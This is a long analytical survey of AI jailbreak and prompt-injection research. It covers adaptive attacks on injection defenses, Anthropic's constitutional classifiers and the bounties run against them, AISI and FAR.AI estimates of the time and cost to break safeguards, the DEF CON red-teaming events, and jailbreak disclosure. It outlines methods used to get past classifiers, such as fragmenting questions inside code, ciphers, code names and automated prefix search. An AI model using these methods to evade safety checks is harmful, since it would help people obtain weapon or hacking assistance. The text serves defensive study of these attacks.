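Some people who build defenses have since adopted the paper's methods. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, adapts the attack by Nasr and colleagues to test its own system. It allowed 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo scenarios, then 500 in a further test with Gemini 2.5. The extra attempts made the attack more successful against older defenses but not against AttriGuard. It would be stronger evidence of the defense's robustness if an outside team failed to break it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) goes further by training a new attacking model for each model it defends.

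Retests have supported the main finding, though sometimes with lower attack success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small open model. The defenses did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases they had picked as vulnerable, so the rate over all cases would probably be lower.

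Others reject the assumption that attackers are unlimited. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same limited number of queries, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may get an attacker noticed. It also lets attacks change only the user's message. These limits make defenses easier to compare, but the paper also restricts attacks to a single message, so its tests would have missed the multi-turn attacks that beat circuit breakers.

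*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found one defense that held. Researchers hid secrets in a model's instructions and ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works for a password because the programmer knows exactly what to block, but it doesn't work for harmful replies in general.

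By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models had improved enough that attacks collected in a large public contest worked on them less than 1% of the time. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved. Their attacker, built at Google DeepMind, is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and get up to 320 attempts per scenario. It succeeded on 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon and on 90 or more against each of the six other models tested.

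The attacker tried to make the model take harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the user had asked it to book a tutor. A model might resist more often if the action were plainly harmful. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether the model follows a stranger's instructions at all, and they point out that harmless steps can add up to an attack, as in Glukhov's ransomware example.

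Adaptive tests can also go out of date if they rely on older models as attackers. Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts when three older Gemini models ran the attack, but when Argon attacked itself, it broke through on 13 of them within the same limit.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defense rather than training alone, but they switched off Google's outside defenses for their main tests. Without those defenses, the strongest attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash on 99 of 100 scenarios. In a smaller test with the defenses on, a weaker attacker with 25 queries beat the same model on 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios, attackers and budgets, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the extra layers.

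## Classifier safeguards and the hours needed to break them

Anthropic measures how hard it is to break the classifiers that keep its models from helping with weapons, which Nasr and colleagues didn't try to do for the defenses they studied. The company offers outsiders money to attack the classifiers and estimates how many hours they spend. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have attacked the same classifiers, and AISI also counts hours, but its testers have drawn less reassuring conclusions.

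### From a written list to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described Anthropic's first version in January 2025. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary English, of what the model may and may not help with. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and prohibits explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns the list into a filter in four steps:

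1. A language model with no refusal training writes questions for each category on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers.
2. Software makes the examples more varied by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A language model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones.
3. Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on these labelled examples. It adds ordinary harmless questions so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything that mentions chemistry.
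4. The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After every token, it estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the reply stops there.

The staff can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new training data, without waiting for examples of real misuse.

### The paid test and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put security ahead of convenience. Over two months, 183 active participants attacked it, knowing how the system was built. They had to find one technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. The team estimated that participants spent over 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, none of which described a technique that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

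The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Nine reports still contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues think many of these exploited the grading rather than getting past the classifiers, either with questions reworded until they were nearly harmless or with long, rambling replies that earned points. One apparent complete success came from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

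An improved version used smaller classifiers. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. On live traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. That increase was not statistically significant, though users with chemistry questions noticed it more.

The paid testers had attacked only the prototype. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a guarded model with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.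 It considered another entrant's jailbreak borderline because that entrant had to supply parts of the answer. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. The four entrants shared $55,000.

### From "no jailbreak" to "too expensive"

Before the challenge produced any results, Anthropic conceded that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak. It claimed only that the remaining ones would take "far more effort" to discover. This goal is more modest than eliminating jailbreaks, which the impossibility proofs suggest no one can do, and developers can measure the effort required.

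Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they worry mainly about someone without training who needs help with almost every step of making a weapon and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Their most successful participant, across all attempts, got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps would have about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. Sharma and colleagues present a similar calculation only as an illustration. It assumes the steps are independent and ignores the possibility that an attacker finds the missing steps in a textbook.

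Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the target, because he thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic's target makes sense for the beginner, who needs nearly all ten answers. Willison's concern applies to attackers such as a chemistry graduate who is stuck on one step and needs only one answer. A contest that rewards universal jailbreaks reveals less about how often the graduate would succeed.

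### What 1,700 hours of testing found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around the first design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, so that the question reached the input classifier only in fragments. They could also have the model answer in metaphors or code names, which the output classifier couldn't interpret because it checked the answer without the question.

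These attacks also make the model perform worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce performance less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. It used 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they put a probe in front of it that uses internal activity the model produces anyway, so it needs almost no extra computing power. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

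Training the probe raised a problem that every filter on a live reply faces, because a harmful answer often starts harmlessly. If a harmful and a harmless answer share the same first paragraph, a simple training method pushes the score for that paragraph toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token t by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the probe's smoothed harm score at that token, the sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange, and τ controls how sharply the weights favor high scores. Tokens where the probe sees no harm get almost no weight, so training doesn't penalise the probe for passing a harmless introduction.

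The paper compares four designs. An attack counts as "high-risk" in this table if it gets at least six of eight forbidden questions answered with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to first design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
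| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest gain. The final version would add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model, assuming the first design still added about 23.7%. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the rate for their own rebuilt copy of the first design was only 0.073%.

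Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop, but no attack that got all eight questions answered at the half-detail standard. People often shorten this to "no universal jailbreak", but a footnote in the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The high-risk attack seems to meet that definition, since it worked on six of the eight.

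According to another footnote, the bounty hunters also failed to get all eight answers from the two-stage design that preceded the final version. Experts outside the bounty program then found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The same could happen to the final version.

One success is also too few to establish how much safer the final version is. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average. If the final version were no safer and attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The two-stage design would average 1.7, so one success is hardly evidence of any difference from that design. The published figures are stronger evidence that Anthropic made its classifiers run on much less compute with no obvious loss of security than that it made them more secure.

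### Ten minutes, then seven hours

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies of AISI said his team had jailbroken every model it had tested, including systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. But he also reported progress. One model took the team about ten minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

Davies credited targeted work by the companies, such as separate classifiers, more than gains in the models' general capability. In a contest his team ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better, which is further evidence against the old hope that greater capability would make models robust.

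Progress was also uneven. With one model, AISI needed about five hours to get answers to the biological questions that the developer had worked hardest to block, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Breaking the safeguards on the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Safeguards did much less to stop attackers who had a model's weights.

The jump from ten minutes to seven hours probably overstates the improvement in one respect, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. The ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing that attack. If the team spent the seven hours devising a new attack, the two numbers measure different kinds of work. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric".

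### An attack that cost $330

Two months later, AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack on the classifiers. The program gradually improves a piece of text placed before a harmful question, using only whether the classifier blocked each attempt. AISI then tested the finished texts on biological misuse questions the program hadn't used, and graded the replies by how many specific technical details they contained.

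Against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% once the testers also improved their prompts. A run took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, the average reached 75.6%, using 800,000 queries and about $210. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty program. AISI identifies the system it beat by its record in the 2025 public challenge and doesn't claim to have broken the version with the probe.

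The $330 leaves out most of the work behind the attack. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The testers also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, whereas an ordinary customer who repeatedly set off the classifier would probably lose the account. AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many messages, because a better classifier for single messages would give the attack program another boundary to search. AISI told both companies before publishing, withheld the code and some details, and says both have added defenses against this attack.

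### Two tests of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date." In April 2026, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for the model in six hours. It worked on all the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied, including ones in which the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI updated its safeguards afterward, but that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

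FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 too and found no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, measures how hard a model is to break in dollars instead of hours. Software combines known tricks, such as claiming to be a licensed expert or writing in a simple cipher, into about 1,500 attacks, and FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using it would pay to find a universal one. An attack counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as hacking or chemical weapons.

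*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $24 for hacking requests and $58 for an attack covering every domain. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. No universal jailbreak was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. That figure is a statistical lower limit based on a failed search, so the true cost could be far higher.

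The time needed could also be much lower for someone using another method. FAR.AI deliberately left adaptive attacks out of its tests, which Adam Gleave of FAR.AI discussed in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. This may be why GPT-5.5 withstood FAR.AI's tests after AISI had broken it in six hours. OpenAI's updates may also have helped, and the two teams used different requests. A good result on the leaderboard is therefore evidence that familiar tricks no longer work on a model, but it doesn't establish how long an expert would need to break it.

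The low prices are easier to interpret, because an attack found for $24 can't be expensive to find. They also make the best safeguards less valuable to the public. An attacker who can't get past Claude's classifiers can try Grok instead, so where both models are capable of helping, the cost of getting the answer is closer to $24 than to $14,000.

### What an attack costs the second attacker

We can compare the different results on one scale if we assume that an expert attacker works alone and charges $150 an hour.

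| Result | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Davies's first model | 10 minutes | $25 |
| AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | 6 | $900 |
| Davies's second model | 7 | $1,050 |
| The high-risk attack on Anthropic's final version | 30 | $4,500 |
| All testing of that version | 1,736 | $260,400 |

The last two rows come from the same test but differ by a factor of almost 60. Hiring the whole crowd would cost $260,400, while someone who already knew which tester would succeed could hire that person for $4,500. The crowd's total includes the hours of everyone who failed, so it overstates what a skilled attacker needs. Prize contests also may not attract the most expensive experts. Anthropic paid out $55,000 for the 2025 challenge, or about $15 per hour of effort.

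The table covers only the first attacker. AISI's automated attack shows how quickly the hours needed can fall for the next one. If its months of research came to 1,000 hours, and rebuilding it took four 40-hour weeks, the next attacker would need only 160 hours.

| Attacker | What they pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | 1,000 hours of research and one run | $150,330 |
| Expert who rebuilds the method | 160 hours and one run | $24,330 |
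| Someone with the code | One run | $330 |
| Someone with a finished text that still works | A few messages | Under $1 |

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government grade jailbreaks partly by this kind of spread. Its scale runs from a jailbreak that only one sophisticated team can reproduce to a prompt that anyone can copy from the internet. The other criteria are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it lasts through long tasks and how dangerous the resulting information is. The criteria don't include the number of hours the first team needed to find the jailbreak.

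Account bans can raise the price of an attack again. Suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries in a run, and the company closes an account after 100 flags. The attacker would then need 3,300 accounts. At $20 each, they would cost $66,000, which is 200 times the original $330. Gleave considers bans weak at present because resellers offer cheap replacement accounts. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each new account more expensive without requiring customers to prove their identity.

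Defenders can also spend heavily on searching for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety document reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost over $700,000. A company benefits more from such a search than an attacker does if it can fix everything the search finds, but the attacker needs only one jailbreak that the company missed.

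### Whether hours are a good measure

The best argument for counting hours is that AISI has broken everything it has tested, so a simple record of broken and unbroken systems would not distinguish a model that took ten minutes to break from one that took seven hours. A company also needs to know which attackers its safeguard will stop. A lone amateur with a few hundred dollars could pay for AISI's $330 run but not for the months of research behind it. AISI likewise says Anthropic's classifiers are meant to resist less skilled people with smaller budgets.

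Other fields also rate security by the effort needed to break it. Manufacturers sell safes rated for the number of minutes they resist an expert with tools. But a burglar who opens one safe has to spend the same time on the next, whereas anyone who gets a copy of a working jailbreak can use it on the same model. Cryptographers also judge a cipher by the best attack they know of, and someone could find a better one at any time. But they can calculate how many steps the known attack needs regardless of who carries it out, while the hours in a jailbreak test depend heavily on who does the testing.

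The hours also depend on the conditions of the test. In Anthropic's public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Both conditions helped the attackers, so the hours could understate what a real attacker would need. On the other hand, a company that reports hours only for biological weapons can leave out the attacks on other subjects that take ten minutes.

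Hours-to-break is a sound measure for comparing versions of a safeguard when similarly skilled testers attack them under the same rules. It's much weaker evidence of how safe a model is. Hours spent without a successful attack are weaker evidence still, because a better group might break the safeguard in 30 hours after another group has failed for 1,700.

Gleave trusts expensive safeguards more than he used to. He has worked in this area for a decade and believed for most of that time that the problem was unsolvable. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one case, stopping a model from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor, which is harder than fooling an image classifier once. According to the episode notes, a determined expert could still break OpenAI's or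 Anthropic's best models in weeks, so the advantage he describes lies in the time and effort an attack takes.

He is less hopeful about requests with both good and bad uses. A company can block a wide range of requests related to biological weapons and accept some silly mistakes, as when Claude Fable 5 treated his question about fermenting sake as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. It can't do the same for hacking, because writing malicious software is too similar to writing an ordinary device driver, and AI companies earn much of their money from coding. Safeguards on the same model can be much harder to break in one of these areas than in the other.

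The number of hours needed to break a safeguard also doesn't show how long the jailbreak will keep working. Suppose a jailbreak takes three 40-hour weeks to find, which costs $18,000 at $150 an hour. That is $18,000 for one day of use if the company blocks it after a day, but $200 a day if it works for 90 days. The cost per user is lower still if the attacker shares it.

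## Public hacking exercises at DEF CON

Anthropic and AISI count the hours that skilled attackers spend trying to get a few kinds of dangerous help out of a model. Organisers at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, instead invited anyone who turned up to make chatbots misbehave in all sorts of ways. They held one event in August 2023 and a very different one a year later. They called both "red teaming", a term that security researchers and AI developers already used for different kinds of work.

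### Fifty minutes with a chatbot

AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran the 2023 event together with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, and the White House backed it. According to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models.

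Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of 21 challenges. Some were typical hacker tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others involved getting a model to produce a wrong sum or a made-up ocean. Participants sent their successes to judges, who awarded points, and the top three each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* says the organisers thought a points contest was the right way to sell the event to the DEF CON crowd.

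The judges received 2,702 submissions. These are some of the success rates from The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024).

| What the chatbot had to do | Submissions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 76% |
| Describe a made-up place as real | 61% |
| Give false legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrect for bias | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
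| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

These percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail. Participants held 17,469 conversations and made about one submission for every six, presumably when they thought they had succeeded, so the rates depend partly on how well people judged their own success. According to the organisers' report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data also didn't label which company's model gave each answer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others models with extra layers of protection, so without labels nobody could use the results to tell which safeguards worked.

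Asking a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts in the contest. Williams-King and colleagues report that the same phrase worked on OpenAI's leading models until July 2024, so the result may depend on the contest's tasks. Asking a question that contained a mistake worked best. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot described Qatar's large iron reserves, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence concluded that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' mistaken beliefs.

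### Paying for flaws in 2024

The second event used a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. A separate classifier called WildGuard screened its conversations. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, DEF CON Franklin's report for policymakers on the convention, puts the total paid at $7,850, shared by 48 people.

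Participants had to find flaws, which the organisers defined as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". In practice, a flaw was a difference between what the model did and what its developers claimed in the model card, the document that describes its abilities and limits. The organisers filled the card with claims that no model could meet so that participants would have plenty to disprove.

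McGregor and colleagues explain the rule with two cases of lawyers who filed court papers citing precedents that a chatbot had invented. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so the security term "vulnerability" doesn't fit well. Chatbots also regularly make mistakes, and one bad answer may fall within the error rate the developer has already admitted. Without a statement of what the model should do, no one can say whether such an answer is a flaw.

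A panel from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged each report on whether the problem mattered, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. Most participants began by submitting single jailbreaks, and the panel sent most reports back. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt and a $500 prize for a systematic failure. Participants could easily mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 prize, so by the end of the day the panel would pay only for jailbreaks that qualified for the $500 prize. One security engineer found these decisions frustrating but continued and earned $2,350.

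To illustrate how a hypothetical report might have fared on the second day, suppose that OLMo, according to its card, refuses at least 95% of requests to write scam messages.

1. A participant gets OLMo to write a scam email by claiming that it is for training bank staff. She submits the conversation. The panel agrees that scams matter but sends the report back, because one failure is compatible with a 95% refusal rate and a single jailbreak no longer earns $50. It asks for 20 different prompts.
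2. She writes 20 requests that use the same pretext for different scams and runs each one ten times. OLMo refuses 164 of the 200 requests, or 82%.
3. The panel checks her evidence. The contest software has logged every prompt and reply, so she can't leave out the refusals. At a 95% refusal rate, about ten requests should have got through, but 36 did. They came from 15 of the 20 prompts, so one odd wording doesn't explain the result.
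4. The panel compares 82% with the 95% on the card, accepts the report and pays her $500. The developers add a warning to the card that the model refuses less reliably when someone presents a scam as training material.

Her report corrects the card, but OLMo will still write the emails until the developers improve the model or its filter. The 95% claim may also be true. If 5% of all scam requests use the training pretext, and OLMo refuses 96% of the others, it refuses 95.3% overall. The rule doesn't settle whether the developers are right to defend their average or the participant is right to point to a weakness that any scammer could use.

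Colin Shea-Blymyer, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raises a similar doubt in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He asks whether a 90% refusal rate for toxic questions about left-handed people would justify changing a model card that claims 95% for minorities in general. He won the prize for the best single submission after he switched from attacking the model to looking for flaws in its model card. He asked OLMo to summarise laws that don't exist, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and it did. The panel wanted 20 prompts instead of his original eight. The developers then added a warning that OLMo's advice doesn't replace a qualified professional's. They had already ruled out legal advice in another document, but participants hadn't seen it.

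The panel also found that it had made a mistake. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software was supposed to return a fixed refusal. Instead, it passed the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. This made jailbreaks easier, and testing OLMo by itself would not have revealed the mistake.

A developer can avoid flaws of this kind by claiming less. Wang and colleagues conceded that their own proposal has the same loophole. McGregor and colleagues compare two ways of writing a card. A developer can rule out uses as they prove unsafe, as the Allen Institute did with legal advice, or it can list the uses it supports and rule out everything else. They think combining the two is probably best. A list of supported uses would tell customers more clearly what they are buying, but neither kind of card would do much to stop someone who wants help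 with a weapon, since that person would ignore it.

### Two meanings of red teaming

The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military exercises in which a red team played the enemy, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* Security companies adopted it for teams that try to get into a client's building or network as a real attacker would. A team imitating a gang that wants payroll records might phone the help desk for a password and never attack the payroll software itself. The client learns whether that gang could succeed against the whole organisation.

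Red teaming at AI developers often meant typing prompts and collecting bad replies. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to do this for one of its early models and published 38,961 of their attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined that exercise and five others, including DEF CON 2023, along with 104 research papers. It found no agreement on who the attacker was, what the attacker could do or who should do the testing. Testers with limited time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce. They found problems in every exercise, but no company withheld its model as a result.

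Two thirds of the papers dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt exclusively with harms that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it loosely enough to cover most kinds of testing. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people. They base this on what companies had made public and acknowledge that companies may do better work in private.

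The *Almanack* is blunter in a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Its main contributor, Sven Cattell, founded AI Village and had helped run both events. He argues that red teaming should look for unknown problems, whereas ordinary evaluations look for known ones, but that AI developers mostly use "red team" to mean "evaluate". He also thinks the public can't properly red-team a model while its documentation doesn't explain what the model is for. Cattell doesn't expect anyone to make models unbreakable, but he wants every break to take substantial resources and stop working soon. He wants people who report flaws to show statistically that a safeguard is too easy to beat.

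Microsoft's red team began with security work in 2018 and has since tested more than 100 AI products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe each test by the system, the person the testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. The team attacks the whole product, including the ordinary software around the model. In one video-processing application, an outdated software component let an attacker reach internal resources through a malicious video file, a weakness that chatting with the model would not have revealed. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

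Microsoft's testers still test whole systems, as security researchers do, but they don't always imitate an attacker. They have played users in distress to see how a chatbot responds. They have also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying a gender, run each prompt 50 times, and counted the men and women. They think it is probably worse for a chatbot to produce harmful text for a user who did nothing wrong than to produce the same text for a user who tricked it.

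Security researchers also disagree among themselves about where to begin. Bullwinkel and colleagues start with the harm a product could do and work backward to the ways someone might cause it. Cattell would start with what the product is for and what it must not do. That approach suits a contest to find where a product breaks its developer's claims, but it requires the developer to be willing to write those claims down.

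### What broad probing can find

Defenders of broad probing reply that testers in an adversary exercise start by deciding who the attacker is and what they want, so they can easily miss harms that need no attacker. The question about Qatar's iron, for example, was not an attack. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) makes the related point that closed, in-house exercises need people far enough from the system's creation to notice unexpected failures. Chowdhury also argues that public events bring in a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional team.

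Some of the best support for red teaming comes from critics such as Feffer and colleagues, who found that in all six of their cases it had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Microsoft's testers also explore abilities that no benchmark measures yet. To test how persuasive a new model might be, they jailbroke it and connected it to speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

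The DEF CON events are weaker evidence that broad probing discovers harms no one had thought of. In 2023 the organisers wrote the 21 challenges in advance, so participants were mostly confirming harms already on a list. The flaw Shea-Blymyer found in 2024, false legal information, was missing from OLMo's model card, but it had been one of the 2023 challenges and had already got lawyers into trouble. The finding was still useful to the Allen Institute, OLMo's developer, because it showed that the card omitted a known danger.

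Red teaming also can't certify that a model is safe. Data & Society warns against using it as a seal of approval, since testers learn only about the tests they run.

### How people use the term in 2025 and 2026

After the 2024 convention, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a model with hostile prompts. CSET considers both this testing and traditional security red teaming important, but says neither can replace the other. A year later, Naz Bozdemir of the bug bounty company HackerOne wrote that speakers at DEF CON had moved on from defining the term to making the work repeatable and tying it to real risks (Bozdemir, in *DEF CON 33*).

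The older disagreement persists, since very different projects are still called "red teaming". In 2025 AISI and Gray Swan ran an "Agent Red-Teaming Challenge", in which competitors tried to make AI agents carry out listed forbidden behaviors and broke every model many times on every behavior. This was closer to a security exercise than the 2023 event because the targets could act, although the organizers had again chosen the goals. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation as a way to raise awareness of how these systems fail and to put communities' concerns first. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the results of a 2026 "AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge" that tested models in several Asia-Pacific languages, following a 2024 contest about harmful stereotypes.

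A company that says it has red-teamed a model could mean several different things. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions that would make the claim easier to judge, including which version the testers attacked, which safeguards were on, how much time they had and whether their resources matched those of a real adversary. By that standard, the 50-minute sessions at the 2023 event were a fair test of what a curious member of the public might do, but a poor test of what an attacker could do in a month.

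## Where and how to report a jailbreak

The 2024 OLMo contest had written rules, prize money and a panel to judge participants' findings. Someone who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot on their own first has to work out whom to tell. Security researchers and software companies agreed years ago on most of the procedure for reporting ordinary web browser bugs.

### How researchers report a software flaw

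Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious web page can read the passwords saved in a popular browser. If she posts this online at once, criminals can use it before the browser's maker has written a fix. If she tells only the company and promises silence, the company may never get around to fixing it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise:

1. She reports the flaw to the company privately, with the steps needed to reproduce it.
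2. She agrees to an embargo, typically a few months in which she doesn't publish.
3. The company writes a fix and sends it to its users.
4. She publishes what she found, so that other programmers can learn from it. For its Chrome browser, Google makes bug reports public automatically 14 weeks after it closes them as fixed.

The arrangement works because she will publish eventually, which gives the company a reason to hurry.

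Faulty code is often in products from many companies, and the researcher who finds it may not know which ones. She can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken in reports, coordinated fixes among the affected companies, managed embargoes and published advisories (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). No single company can keep the flaw secret forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call coordinated disclosure a compromise won after a long struggle between researchers and vendors.

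### Following a jailbreak through the same steps

Now suppose she instead finds a universal jailbreak that gets chatbots from three companies to explain how to make a chemical weapon.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak has to work out where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and even more hadn't heard of CERT/CC. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Anonymity could matter to the researcher because asking a chatbot for weapon instructions violates the developer's usage policy, even as a test.

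The company then has to reproduce the jailbreak. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google explains why this is harder than with ordinary software. If a reported prompt doesn't work, the staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the prompt works only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, an employee who tries it 20 times has an 18% chance of seeing it work, and would need 299 tries for a 95% chance.

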